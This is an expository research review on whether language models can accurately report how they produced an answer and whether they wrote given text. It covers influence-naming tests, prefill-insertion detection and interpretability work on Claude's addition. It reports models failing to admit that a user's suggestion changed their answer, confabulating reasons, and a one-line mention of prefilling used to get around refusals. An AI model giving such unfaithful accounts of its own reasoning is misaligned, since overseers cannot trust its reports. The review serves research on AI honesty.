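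*Memory GAPS* (Chauvet, 2024) tested a small Mistral model with one of Tulving's experiments comparing recognition with recall. When the word list and the question were in the same prompt, the model accepted every studied word and rejected every new one. When the list came earlier in a conversation, the model could no longer tell studied words from new ones, accepting 46% of the former and 41% to 50% of the latter, depending on the type of new word. In Tulving's experiment, people tested after a delay accepted 71% of the studied words and at most 20% of the new ones.

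Recollection in Tulving's sense involves retrieving details of an occasion and being aware of having experienced it, and none of these successes meets that definition. A model with the list in its prompt can look the word up. In Orhan's experiment, training made the studied sentences more probable, which doesn't require a record of when they appeared in training or what appeared with them. Even a perfect completion retrieves only the sentence's content. A closer test would be to ask the model for details of the occasion, such as which other sentences were in the same training batch, but a correct answer still wouldn't show that the model was aware of having experienced it.

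A low loss on a statement doesn't show that a model has stored the fact. The model may assign a high probability to "Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden" just because the name looks Swedish.

### Why a score of 80% may mean nothing

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which it recalled 80, inferred 15 and guessed 5. If it labels every answer "recalled", 80% of its labels are correct, even though they don't distinguish the answers it recalled from those it inferred or guessed.

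Balanced accuracy corrects for this. The researcher calculates the share of correct labels separately for each process and averages the results. The model that always writes "recalled" gets 100% for recalled answers and 0% for the other two kinds, so its balanced accuracy is (100% + 0% + 0%)/3, or about 33%. Choosing labels at random would give the same score on average.

Now suppose that another model produces these labels for the same mix of answers:

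| Actual process | Labelled "recalled" | Labelled "inferred" | Labelled "guessed" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled (80) | 60 | 14 | 6 | 75% |
| Inferred (15) | 4 | 9 | 2 | 60% |
| Guessed (5) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 60% |

This table is called a confusion matrix. Of the 100 labels, 72 are correct, fewer than for the model that always writes "recalled". But the balanced accuracy is (75 + 60 + 60)/3, or 65%, almost twice that model's.

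A reader who sees only the labels needs to know how often each label is correct, which can be calculated from the columns. The model recalled 60 of the 65 answers labelled "recalled" (92%), but guessed only 3 of the 11 labelled "guessed". The "guessed" label is usually wrong in this example because recalled answers are so common that even a small mislabelled share of them outnumbers the real guesses.

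The example also shows why a test needs enough answers of each kind. With only five guesses, changing the label on one of them would shift the balanced accuracy by almost seven percentage points.

### Asking models what they relied on

Few studies appear to have directly tested whether the labels "recalled", "inferred" and "guessed" match how a model produced each answer. The closest ones examine whether something in the prompt affected an answer, and don't score these three labels.

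Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, asked models trivia questions with a user's suggested answer. Each response had to end with a line beginning "RELIED ON" that named any information the answer depended on, or "none". The researchers then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it in at most one rerun. They counted it as non-influential if the model had originally given a different answer, or if it gave the suggested answer in at least three reruns. They excluded the remaining cases, in which the model had originally given the suggested answer and gave it again in exactly two reruns.

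The test covered eleven frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 1,708 questions with both right and wrong suggestions. The models' balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, where chance is 0.50 because there are two categories. Nine of the models named the suggestion in 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference.

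The required line doesn't seem to explain why the models failed to name influential suggestions. The researchers also searched the rest of the responses and found an admission that the answer followed the suggestion in at most 3% of the influential cases they examined. They then gave smaller open models a precise instruction to name information only if the answer would have been different without it. Qwen3-8B still named only about one in five influential suggestions, while Qwen3-14B named most of them but also nearly half of the non-influential ones.

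This test can count a model as uninfluenced when it did use the suggestion, because it would have given the same answer anyway. The removal methods that Trinh and colleagues tested have the same weakness. Also, "none" doesn't distinguish between recalled, inferred and guessed answers.

### Labels that models learn to write

Researchers can also train models to produce labels. In 2024, Jin and colleagues used separate tokens for memory and reasoning. Training can make labels more consistent, but their meaning depends on how the researchers decided which labels were correct.

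Zhou and colleagues trained models on their own responses, changing only the final line to match the result of the removal test. This raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86. When they shuffled the labels among the training examples, balanced accuracy was 0.50, so practising the format alone didn't help.

The accuracy of the labels also depended on where the model wrote them. Another version of Qwen3-8B learned to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning trace. Its labels in the trace reached a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but those in the final line stayed at 0.50.

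The skill also transferred unevenly. A model trained only on user suggestions became worse at attributing answers to search tools, and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.53. It had learned to write either "your suggested answer" or "none". Training on four kinds of information fixed this, and the improvement partly carried over to new kinds. A model trained to write "recalled" and "inferred" might similarly learn to attach the labels to certain kinds of question.

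Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained a model to answer questions from documents and add a label to each sentence. The label identifies the supporting source sentences and classifies the relation to each:

- Quotation: the answer copies or closely paraphrases the source.
- Compression: the answer summarises information from one or more source sentences.
- Inference: the answer states a conclusion that logically follows from the source.

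GPT-4o proposed labels for the sentences of existing reference answers, and human experts checked the labels. The researchers first trained the model Qwen3-8B on such examples, then rewarded it for writing answers and labels that matched the references. A label counted as correct only if its document, sentence and relation all matched the reference.

The trained model scored 51 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missing and wrong labels. The untrained version scored 33, and the best other model tested scored 45. Models generally did best on quotation and worse on compression and inference.

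But these scores measure how a sentence relates to a document, and a label can describe that relation correctly even if the model produced the sentence in a different way. Suppose one document states that Lindgren was born in Vimmerby and another that Vimmerby is in Sweden. A model might ignore both and retrieve "Sweden" directly from its weights. "Inference" would still be scored as correct because the answer follows from the documents, but it would be wrong as a source label. The reference labels existed before the model wrote anything, so they can't depend on how it produced its answer.

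Wei and colleagues' labels don't show how the model produced a claim, but they do help readers check it, since a quotation needs a different check from an inference.

Other systems get their labels from outside the model. *Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) describes software that looks for an answer in a fixed order. It checks its store of earlier claims, then asks the language model, then searches a collection of documents and finally tries to derive the answer with a rule. It labels each claim "parametric", "retrieved", "inferred" or "told" (by the user), and so keeps a record of how each claim was produced, which an ordinary language model lacks.

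That log does not record what happens inside the model. "Parametric" means only that the answer came from the model, which might have recalled, inferred or guessed it, and Cochinescu acknowledges that the boundary between "parametric" and "inferred" is ambiguous. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) uses a separately trained classifier, not the model itself, to sort memorised text into categories that include "guess", "recite" and "recollect".

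### Ruling out simpler explanations

A test of source labels also needs controls for what else might have produced them.

One control is to show a second model the question, the answer and any reasoning trace, and have it assign source labels too. If it does as well as the model that wrote the answer, the labels could have come from the visible text. In Zhou and colleagues' test, even a simple rule did about as well as the trained models. The rule was to assume that a suggestion mattered whenever the answer agreed with it. Its balanced accuracy was 0.76 to 0.89, mainly because models rarely give the suggested wrong answer without the suggestion.

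The researchers therefore looked separately at answers that agreed with the suggestion, where the rule doesn't help. Training raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on these from 0.49 to 0.77. They also trained a classifier to predict whether the suggestion had influenced the model, using only the question and the suggested answer. It scored an AUC of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. Adding the model's label raised this to 0.87, so the label contained information that this classifier couldn't get from the text. A stronger classifier might have got more from the text. Zhou and colleagues claim only that the labels are accurate, not that the model introspects.

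Another control is to predict the process from the model's confidence alone. Zhou and colleagues had the untrained model indicate whether it knew each answer, assuming that a suggestion matters more when the model doesn't know. On 500 questions, predictions from this measure had a balanced accuracy of 0.66 for answers that agreed with the suggestion, compared with 0.80 for the trained Qwen3-8B's labels. A better measure of confidence could narrow the gap.

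In a forced choice, researchers should also vary the order and names of the options. If "recalled" always comes first and the model tends to pick the first option, its scores will overstate how well it identifies recalled answers and understate how well it identifies guesses. A fixed preference like this can't explain why a label changes between two runs with identical options.

### The same-answer comparison

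The strictest control keeps the question and answer the same and changes only how the model produced the answer. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but its models had to choose between "context" (a document in the prompt) and "knowledge" (the model's own), not between recalled, inferred and guessed.

Four models with 7 to 32 billion weights received a one-sentence document and a simple question, such as what the capital of France is. When the document was "The capital of France is Paris", the models answered "Paris" and reported "context" as the source. When the document was an irrelevant sentence about snow, they gave the same answer but reported "knowledge".

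Any reader could choose these labels by looking at the document, so the researchers used the way models store their earlier work. For each token, a model keeps numbers that later tokens can draw on, known as the key-value cache. The researchers edited this cache after the model had answered and before they asked for the source:

1. They removed the document's part of the cache or replaced it with that of another document. The models' reports never changed, even though the models could quote the new document when asked. They were therefore not simply comparing the answer with the document available at that point.
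2. They left the document alone and replaced the cache for the question and answer with that of a run that had read a different document. The words of the question and answer were identical in both runs. The report now matched the other run in every case, for all four models.

For example, a model that had read about snow and answered "Paris" now reported "context", although its document still didn't mention France. The visible words couldn't explain this change, because the label depended on what the model had computed while processing the question and answer. The result was almost as clear with longer Wikipedia paragraphs, where 97% to 100% of reports followed the transplanted cache.

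The stored numbers also seem to be related to which source the model uses. In the two smaller models, the researchers found a direction in these numbers that could switch the model's report of its source. They then applied it while the model was still answering a question whose document contained a false answer, such as "The capital of France is Tokyo". Pushing the numbers towards memory changed the answer from the document's to the remembered one in 71% of runs for one model and 51% for the other, even though the instructions were to follow the document.

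The experiment doesn't show how accurate such labels are in general, because the researchers kept only runs in which the model gave the expected answer and report. It also doesn't show what the labels track. When the document states that Paris is the capital, a model could read the answer there or retrieve it from its weights, and the experiment didn't establish which it did. Afendulev and colleagues note that the stored information might represent whether the document contained the answer, whether the model used it, or both. It may also include the model's confidence, which is probably higher after the model reads a sentence that supports the answer.

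### What a label has to add

The purpose of these controls can be expressed in one condition:

I(L; P | Q, A, C) > 0

L is the label and P is the process that generated the claim. Q is everything in the prompt, A is everything the model wrote before the label, including any reasoning trace, and C is the model's confidence. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The condition is that the label must still provide information about the process to someone who already knows the prompt, what the model wrote before the label, and the model's confidence.

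Suppose a model answers "Peru" to 100 questions about invented people such as Ada Merrin, always with the same confidence. It recalls the answer half the time and infers it the other half, and the questions give no clue to which. Without labels, an observer has a 50% chance of identifying the process behind each answer, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the labels are right 80% of the time for both processes, they reduce that uncertainty by about 0.28 bits. If the model always writes "recalled", or chooses between the two labels at random, the labels don't reduce it at all.

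Researchers can estimate how much information a label adds by training two classifiers to predict the process that produced an answer. One uses the prompt, answer and confidence, and the other also uses the label. If the second classifier predicts better on new answers, the label adds information. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of 0.78 with 0.87 works this way, but their classifier didn't include a measure of confidence.

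If a model labeled every recalled answer "inferred" and every inferred answer "recalled", all of its labels would be wrong, but they would still provide the full bit of information, because an observer could swap them. A test therefore has to report both how much information the labels add and how often they name the right process.

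## Whether models can tell their own words from words they were given

Researchers often can't be sure whether a model recalled an answer or inferred it, but they know who wrote each word in a conversation. This makes "I wrote that" and "you gave me that" the easiest source labels to check. However, a model could apply these labels correctly every time and still be unable to tell a recalled answer from a guess, because the labels don't cover how it came up with its words.

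### The word-pair test

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* adapted the human word-pair experiments for six open models. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion weights, and the others were Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4. For some pairs, the model was given both words, such as "bed" and "sleep", and had to copy the second. For others, it was given only the first word and had to supply the second itself. It also rated how related the two words were, labelled the second word "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own), and rated its confidence in that label from 1 to 6.

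In the first experiment (3,456 trials), the models labelled each word straight away. In one version they did all four tasks in a single reply, and in the other they did them in four successive turns. All six models labelled 100% of their own words "internal" in both versions.

This perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the blank was still in the context window when the model chose its label. A model that always answered "internal" would also score 100% on its own words, so the supplied words are a better test. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 94.4% of these correctly in the single-reply version and 100% in the four-turn version, so it clearly distinguished the two sources. Gemma 3 12B labelled only 47.9% correctly in the four-turn version, claiming about half of the supplied words as its own.

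### When the model copies the wrong word

Some wrong labels began with a copying error. For example, a model might receive "bed" and "sleep", report the second word as "pillow", and label it "internal". The test counts that label as wrong because the researchers supplied a second word. But "pillow" was the model's own word, so the label correctly describes what it wrote. The researchers call such errors reading hallucinations and accept that asking where the word came from no longer makes proper sense after one.

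Copying errors were the strongest predictor of wrong labels in the first experiment. When the models copied a word correctly, they usually labelled it correctly. But copying errors don't explain all the failures. In the single-reply version, Gemma 3 12B miscopied 63.2% of the supplied words, yet it correctly labelled all 53 that it copied accurately. In the four-turn version, which split up the task, it miscopied 10.4% of the words but correctly labelled only 53.5% of those it copied accurately.

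Closely related words tend to make people confuse sources, but the models copied such words slightly more accurately, probably because they would have predicted them anyway.

### The delayed test

In the second experiment, the models first worked through 10 or 20 word pairs, half of them complete and half with a blank. The researchers then showed them the first word of each pair and asked where the second had come from. In half the runs, the models also received feedback on each answer. There were 4,800 runs and 72,000 source judgements.

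The models labelled 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the supplied words correctly. Guessing would give 50%. The averages with and without feedback show where the difference came from:

| | Own words labelled correctly | Supplied words labelled correctly | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.6% |

Without feedback, the models labelled 76% of the supplied words "external", but they also gave this label to 62% of their own words. Much of their higher accuracy on supplied words therefore came from a preference for answering "external". In 376 of 400 runs without feedback, one version of Gemma 3 27B labelled all its own words "external". Feedback removed this preference on average, but it didn't make the labels more accurate overall.

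The researchers' own measure of how well the models distinguished the sources supports the simpler explanation that the models tend to answer "external". The researchers instead think these results fit the source-monitoring framework.

### d′ and Type 2 AUC

That measure is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which separates the ability to distinguish two sources from a preference for one answer. Here, a hit is answering "internal" for one of the model's own words, and a false alarm is answering "internal" for a supplied word. The formula is

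d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A model that answers "internal" for 84% of its own words and 16% of the supplied ones has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. If it answers "internal" for 20% of both, its d′ is 0, even though it labels 80% of the supplied words correctly. A negative d′ means that the model tends to swap the labels.

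Without feedback, most of the models had a d′ near zero in the delayed test. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 2.01 after 10 word pairs and 1.62 after 20. With feedback, its d′ after 10 pairs rose to 2.28. The researchers call this condition set size 20 because they also count the 10 test questions. Each 10-pair run had only five words from each source, so the highest possible d′ was about 2.8.

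Feedback had the opposite effect on Gemma 3 12B, whose d′ after 10 pairs was −0.95. Random guessing would average about zero, so the labels probably contained some information about the source, but the model reversed them. The researchers would have to examine the model's activations to find out why.

The second measure, Type 2 AUC, shows whether a model is more confident when its label is right. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

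When Llama 3.3 70B reached its best d′ of 2.28, its Type 2 AUC fell to 0.34. Its labels had become more accurate, but it now tended to give higher confidence to wrong labels than to right ones, so low confidence was a poor guide to which labels were wrong.

This result needs care because the measure can't be calculated for runs without mistakes, and Llama had many such runs. The measure also combines supplied words with the model's own. If a model is more confident about supplied words and makes most of its mistakes on them, its score can fall below 0.5 even if its confidence is informative within each kind. Something like this seems to have happened here, because Llama's confidence about supplied words alone became more informative with feedback.

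Across all six models, confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy in the delayed test. Within a run, the average confidence rating, on a scale from 1 to 6, was 0.001 points higher for correct labels than for wrong ones. The ratings depended far more on which model gave them.

### What a failure on this test means

People who take the delayed test have to remember the word pairs. The models didn't, because the whole conversation, including every blank, was meant to stay in their context window. A simple program could have scored 100% by searching for the first word of each pair and checking whether a blank followed it. A model that failed hadn't used the text available to it, which is weak evidence about whether it has access to its own processing, and a perfect score wouldn't show that it does.

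The models may not have had access to all the text. The researchers left the maximum context length at the default of the software that ran the models. If a conversation exceeded that limit, the earliest pairs may have dropped out, and the model would have had to guess. Llama 3.3 70B's high scores suggest this didn't happen often, at least for that model.

Copying errors explain less of the mislabelling here than in the immediate test. Without feedback, the models correctly labelled only 79% of the supplied words they had copied accurately. With feedback, they correctly labelled 53% of such words, slightly less than the 59% for words they had miscopied.

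The researchers note that they tested only two model families, with simple word pairs and one kind of feedback. They also set the temperature to 0, so the software always chose the most likely token. Because the models are small or older open models, these error rates are weak evidence about current frontier models.

### How models use the markers in a conversation

In an ordinary chat, a model has direct evidence of who wrote what, because the chat software marks each message as coming from the user, the model (the "assistant") or the operator, whose instructions form the "system" message. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested whether 25 open models, including recent ones such as Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash, use these markers. They placed the same text in each of the three roles and asked the model who had written it.

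Only seven of the 25 models identified the messages in their own role. Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, gave the answer "you" a probability of 77% for these messages and at most 7% for the others. The other 18 models failed even though the marker was in their context window. Reasoning before answering helped some models but not others.

The researchers also compared the models' activations for the three versions of each text. In 13 models, the activations for the version in the model's own role were distinct from those for the other two. These 13 included all seven models that recognised their messages, which would have about a 0.4% chance of happening if recognition were unrelated to having distinct activations. The other six also had distinct activations for their own role but didn't use them to answer the question.

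Li and colleagues tested whether the answers depended on this mark by editing it in six of the seven models that recognised their own messages. When they replaced the mark on the model's own message with that of a user message, the rate of "you" answers fell to 7% or less in every model. The reverse edit made the models claim user messages as their own more often, though sometimes only slightly. Random edits of the same size had much less effect, and the edited models could still find the last number in a message.

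The edits also changed how some models behaved in a number-guessing game where they weren't asked about authorship. A message said that whoever had written it was in charge of the game, so the model had to work out whether to set the number or guess it. The mark therefore affects more than the wording of one answer.

As in Afendulev and colleagues' experiment, the label depended on something inside the model while the text stayed the same. But the marker represents the role in which a message appears, so it is wrong about the author if someone else writes a message and places it in the model's turn. The model then needs other evidence to notice the error.

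### Words put in the model's mouth

Prefilling means placing text in a model's turn. Some people use it to get around a model's refusals, and researchers use it to test how the model continues. Lindsey used it to study whether Claude models can tell if they meant to say a word.

In one experiment, a researcher showed models a sentence, such as one about a clock ticking on a wall, and asked which word came to mind. He then replaced each model's answer with a random, unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it or had said it by accident. The models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

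A model could tell that "bread" wasn't its own word by rereading the sentence and judging the word an odd response. It could also compare "bread" with what it had been about to say, since its earlier activations contain a prediction of the next word. To distinguish these possibilities, Lindsey added the concept of bread to the activations for the sentence, before the word appeared. The text of the conversation stayed the same, but the model became less likely to call the word an accident.

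Planting an unrelated concept didn't have the same effect, and neither did planting "bread" after the word had appeared, while the model was reading the question about it. This rules out the explanation that any disturbance, or planting "bread" at any point, makes the model accept the word. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, and smaller in many of the others.

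The experiment shows that the judgement depends partly on the model's earlier activations, not only on the visible words. It is less clear whether these activations amount to an intention. Planting "bread" may have made the word seem like a natural response, as a sentence that mentioned a bakery would. The two explanations are hard to separate in this task because the model was supposed to say whatever the sentence brought to mind. Lindsey suggests a fairly simple mechanism that checks how well a word fits the model's earlier predictions.

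Such a check could be useful without revealing who wrote a word. At higher temperatures, the software sometimes picks an unlikely token, so a model can produce a word it didn't predict. Someone else can also insert the word the model was about to write.

The check also couldn't distinguish "recalled" from "inferred". "Sweden" would match the model's earlier prediction whether the model retrieved Astrid Lindgren's birthplace or inferred it from her name, and in both cases the model could correctly say that it meant the word. To label the answer, it would also need information about where the prediction came from.

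When a model accepted the planted word, its claim to have meant the word depended on its earlier activations. But it also confabulated a reason why the word had come to mind.

### Can frontier models spot inserted text?

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models notice such insertions when their activations aren't manipulated. They asked harmless questions, such as whether the model preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept those a model answered the same way in seven phrasings. They then inserted text arguing for one of the options, either as part of the model's reasoning, as the start of its answer or as a complete earlier reply. Finally, they asked the model whether the text was its own, allowing only "me" or "not me" as an answer.

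Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its usual preference, depending on where they were placed. It never flagged its own text, so its answer "not me" was reliable in this test. Its answer "me" was much less reliable, and would be correct only 52% to 61% of the time if half of the texts were insertions.

The model may be more capable than this suggests. In the main test it had to answer without reasoning first, and with the most effective prompting it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. However, only four of the models studied did better than chance in the main test.

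A model's answer about authorship also often failed to match its behaviour. When the inserted text was a complete earlier reply, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 28% of cases while still claiming the inserted text as its own. When the insertion was the start of an answer, the model more often denied writing the text but continued in line with it. Returning to its usual preference doesn't prove that the model had noticed the insertion, since it may just have preferred indie games.

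Wang and colleagues found that an unfamiliar writing style mainly affected whether the model called the text foreign, while an unfamiliar opinion mainly affected whether it changed course. An outside reader who knew how Claude usually writes could also use style to identify foreign text. Much of this ability therefore resembles how people infer a memory's source from its features.

Models also rely on cues that have little to do with authorship. In transcripts of software repair tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to label successful attempts as their own than failed ones. Some transcripts contained hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by mistake. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence about authorship, and removing them changed the results considerably.

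Accuracy also depended on the type of conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 was good at distinguishing its own software transcripts from others but was near chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the reverse. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" to almost all the software transcripts, including most of the successful ones it had written. If the researchers had tested it only on other models' work, it would have seemed excellent at spotting insertions.

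When Claude Opus 4.5 received transcripts of harmful behavior attributed to it, it correctly denied writing 88% of them. This figure warrants caution because the researchers had no harmful transcripts that the model had really written, so they couldn't check whether it would have denied those too.

Models may also fail to mention an insertion unless someone asks. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by Africa, Souly and colleagues from the same team, reported that the ability to detect insertions was shallow, varied between models and datasets, and rarely appeared unprompted in conversation.

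### Do source labels survive in an assistant's memory?

Some assistants keep notes between conversations and shorten them to save space, which can remove even correct source labels. For example, "Probably born in Sweden, guessed from her name" may become "born in Sweden", and in the next conversation the model will read its old guess as a fact.

Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested how to prevent this. He wrote 60 claims, each with information about its source and certainty. In one version, this information stood in brackets after the claim. In the other, it had its own labelled lines, such as "SOURCE" and "CERTAINTY". Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compressed each note, along with seven unrelated ones, to a total of 25 or 12 words. A model that didn't know which version it was reading judged whether the result still presented the claim as qualified:

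| Test | Kept with labelled lines | Kept with brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 30.3% | 14.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 56.1% | 40.8% |
| Haiku 4.5, 60 new claims | 28.6% | 13.1% |

Labelled lines helped by about 15 percentage points in each test. The test in the last row is the most convincing because Kwon published his prediction and the rule for judging it beforehand. An earlier version with only ten claims showed no clear effect.

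Even with labelled lines, Haiku dropped most of the qualifications from its notes. Sometimes it dropped the whole claim too, which is safer than keeping the claim as a fact. With the 25-word limit, Haiku stated 28% of the claims with bracketed information as unqualified facts, compared with 11% of those with labelled lines.

Kwon also tested which part of the format mattered. Adding labels helped both models, but making the note longer didn't help either one. Writing the source and certainty as full sentences helped Haiku but made no difference to Sonnet. He compares the labelled lines to evidentials, such as the Turkish verb endings. Those endings didn't improve people's memory for sources, but an assistant's note keeps the marking, so the assistant doesn't have to reconstruct it later.

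The effect may be smaller in ordinary use, since Kwon wrote the notes himself and found little difference when there was more room. Both models also come from Anthropic, and Haiku judged its own compressed notes. Kwon labelled 50 results by hand without knowing their format and agreed with the judging model on 86% of them.

His labels describe where a claim came from in the outside world, such as a rumour from a colleague. He didn't test "recalled", "inferred" or "guessed". The format also worked less well when sources disagreed. In one note, the sales team named Helsinki as the office in charge of a client while the account plan listed Berlin, and both had to fit on the single "SOURCE" line.

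## When the stated process is not the process used

People who explain a choice sometimes sincerely name a cause that had little to do with it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that this happens often, because people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. A source label such as "I worked it out" is also a report about a process, so it can be wrong in the same way. Language models make similar mistakes, and in a few cases researchers have traced a model's computation well enough to identify the process it used instead of the one it described.

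### People explaining their choices

In one study, researchers running a fake consumer survey in a shopping mall asked passers-by to compare four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by about four to one, according to *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, virtually everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked about it directly.

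Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people in this situation work out what could plausibly have caused their choice and report that, rather than remembering how they made it. Better fabric is a plausible reason to prefer a pair of stockings, but being on the right isn't. This method gives a correct report when the real cause is also plausible. Someone who picks the softest of four different pairs may rightly say that softness decided it, but Nisbett and Wilson would attribute the correct answer to a good theory of how people shop, not to insight into the decision.

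People can also be unaware that a process took place. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own views and changed their opinions as a result. When the researchers asked them what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinions. Control participants remembered their earlier opinions accurately. Someone whose opinion had changed in the experiment might sincerely say they had long held the new one.

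Nisbett and Wilson noted that people are usually stumped when asked how they remember or perceive things, but explain their choices and preferences fluently. Their example, taken from the psychologist George Miller, is your mother's maiden name. It comes to mind at once when someone asks for it, but if they then ask how you came up with it, you can probably say only that it just came to you. That answer explains little, but it is close to a correct use of "recalled". An invented account seems more likely for "inferred", because people expect an inference to come with reasons.

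*The limits of introspection* summarises another experiment, in which researchers gave people lists of words along with questions and asked whether the words had influenced their answers. People's judgements were effectively random. They sometimes denied an influence that was probably there and sometimes reported one that probably wasn't. Zhou and colleagues ran much the same experiment on models, testing whether they name a user's suggestion as an influence.

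In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but found no experimental programme that continued its work. Johansson and Hall had introduced a method for continuing it in 2005, called choice blindness. Participants choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter sometimes uses sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Many participants don't notice the swap and explain why they preferred the face they had rejected. A shopper's stated reason in the stocking study could have played some part in the choice, but a feature found only in the swapped-in face can't have been a reason for choosing the original.

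The stocking study remains controversial. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who rely on it have misidentified what introspection is supposed to be about. A shopper who says she liked the knit may be right about what she was thinking when she decided, even if the position of the stockings had made the knit look better to her. Her account would then be incomplete, but she wouldn't have made it up. Other critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. These critics reanalysed data from one of Nisbett's studies and found evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them.

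### Reports made while thinking

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on what the person was attending to. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem can say what is in their short-term memory, and doing so barely changes how they solve it. But someone who is asked about something they never attended to has no memory of it and must infer an answer. Shoppers presumably paid no attention to the position of the stockings, so Ericsson and Simon would expect them to give wrong answers about its effect.

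People also forget the details of their thinking after a series of tasks, and to answer a question such as "How did you do these tasks?" they need a generalisation that they may never have formed. Practice makes a process automatic, so there are fewer intermediate steps to report. For example, a child who adds 6 to 9 by counting up to 15 can describe the counting, but an adult who knows the sum by heart can report only the answer.

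One of Ericsson and Simon's examples suggests a better format for source labels. Suppose a researcher asks people whether they used subgoals to solve a problem. A "yes" is weak evidence because someone could easily say it without remembering any. If they immediately name a specific subgoal that fits both the problem and other evidence about how they solved it, the report is harder to explain unless they remember it. Similarly, "inferred from her surname" is easier to check than "inferred" alone, because it identifies a step that a researcher can remove to see whether the answer changes.

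Response times on simple sums could help check people's labels, because a person can retrieve the answer to 6 + 9 from memory, work it out by counting, or guess. Retrieving is usually faster than counting, and counting takes longer when there is more to count. If people answer quickly when they report retrieving, and take longer with larger numbers only when they report counting, their labels probably depend on the process they used. Response times are less useful for judging a single answer, since a quick count can be as fast as a slow retrieval.

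### What Claude does when it adds

With language models, researchers can examine the computation itself. Anthropic's researchers did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, when they traced the two paths it uses to add 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a result near 92. The other path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

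When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described carrying the 1. They also traced the "95" in this conversation and found the same two paths, so the model hadn't switched to the schoolbook method.

They attribute this to the model learning to add and to describe addition separately. To predict the "95" after "36 + 59 =", training adjusts the model's weights until they produce the right digits, and any method that does so will work. To predict the text after "How did you get that?", the weights must produce what people write in reply, which is about carrying the 1. Training doesn't check the explanation against the calculation, so the two can differ without making the model's predictions worse.

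A one-word source label might still have been acceptable here, because a broad label can be right even when the detailed explanation behind it is false. "Inferred" fits the calculation the model described, and arguably the one it performed, although that one also relies on a memorised table of single-digit sums.

The components that handle 6 + 9 are also active in text that contains no sum. In one example, the model was completing a reference to an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the components for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The model had therefore calculated at least the last digit. Most people would expect a publication year in a reference to be recalled, so a model that chose its labels by what sounds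 plausible would wrongly label this one "recalled".

Other models add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add two numbers by manipulating the numbers' helices, using what they call the "Clock" algorithm. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works with circular representations of numbers. People hardly ever describe addition this way, so a model that imitates human explanations will rarely explain its own method correctly.

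A model's explanation is more likely to be correct when the model reached its answer the way a person would. Anthropic's researchers described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant and had pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. The model chose visual disturbances. Its explanation was that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt hadn't mentioned pre-eclampsia, but components that represent it were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead chose decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder and bile duct problems.

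The explanation therefore named a step that the answer depended on. But any doctor who read the case could have given the same explanation, and so could a model that had learned only how doctors explain themselves. Nisbett and Wilson's theory allows for correct reports of this kind. Researchers would have to alter the stored record of the earlier step after the model answers, and see whether the explanation changes, to show that the explanation drew on that step.

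### Actions that never took place

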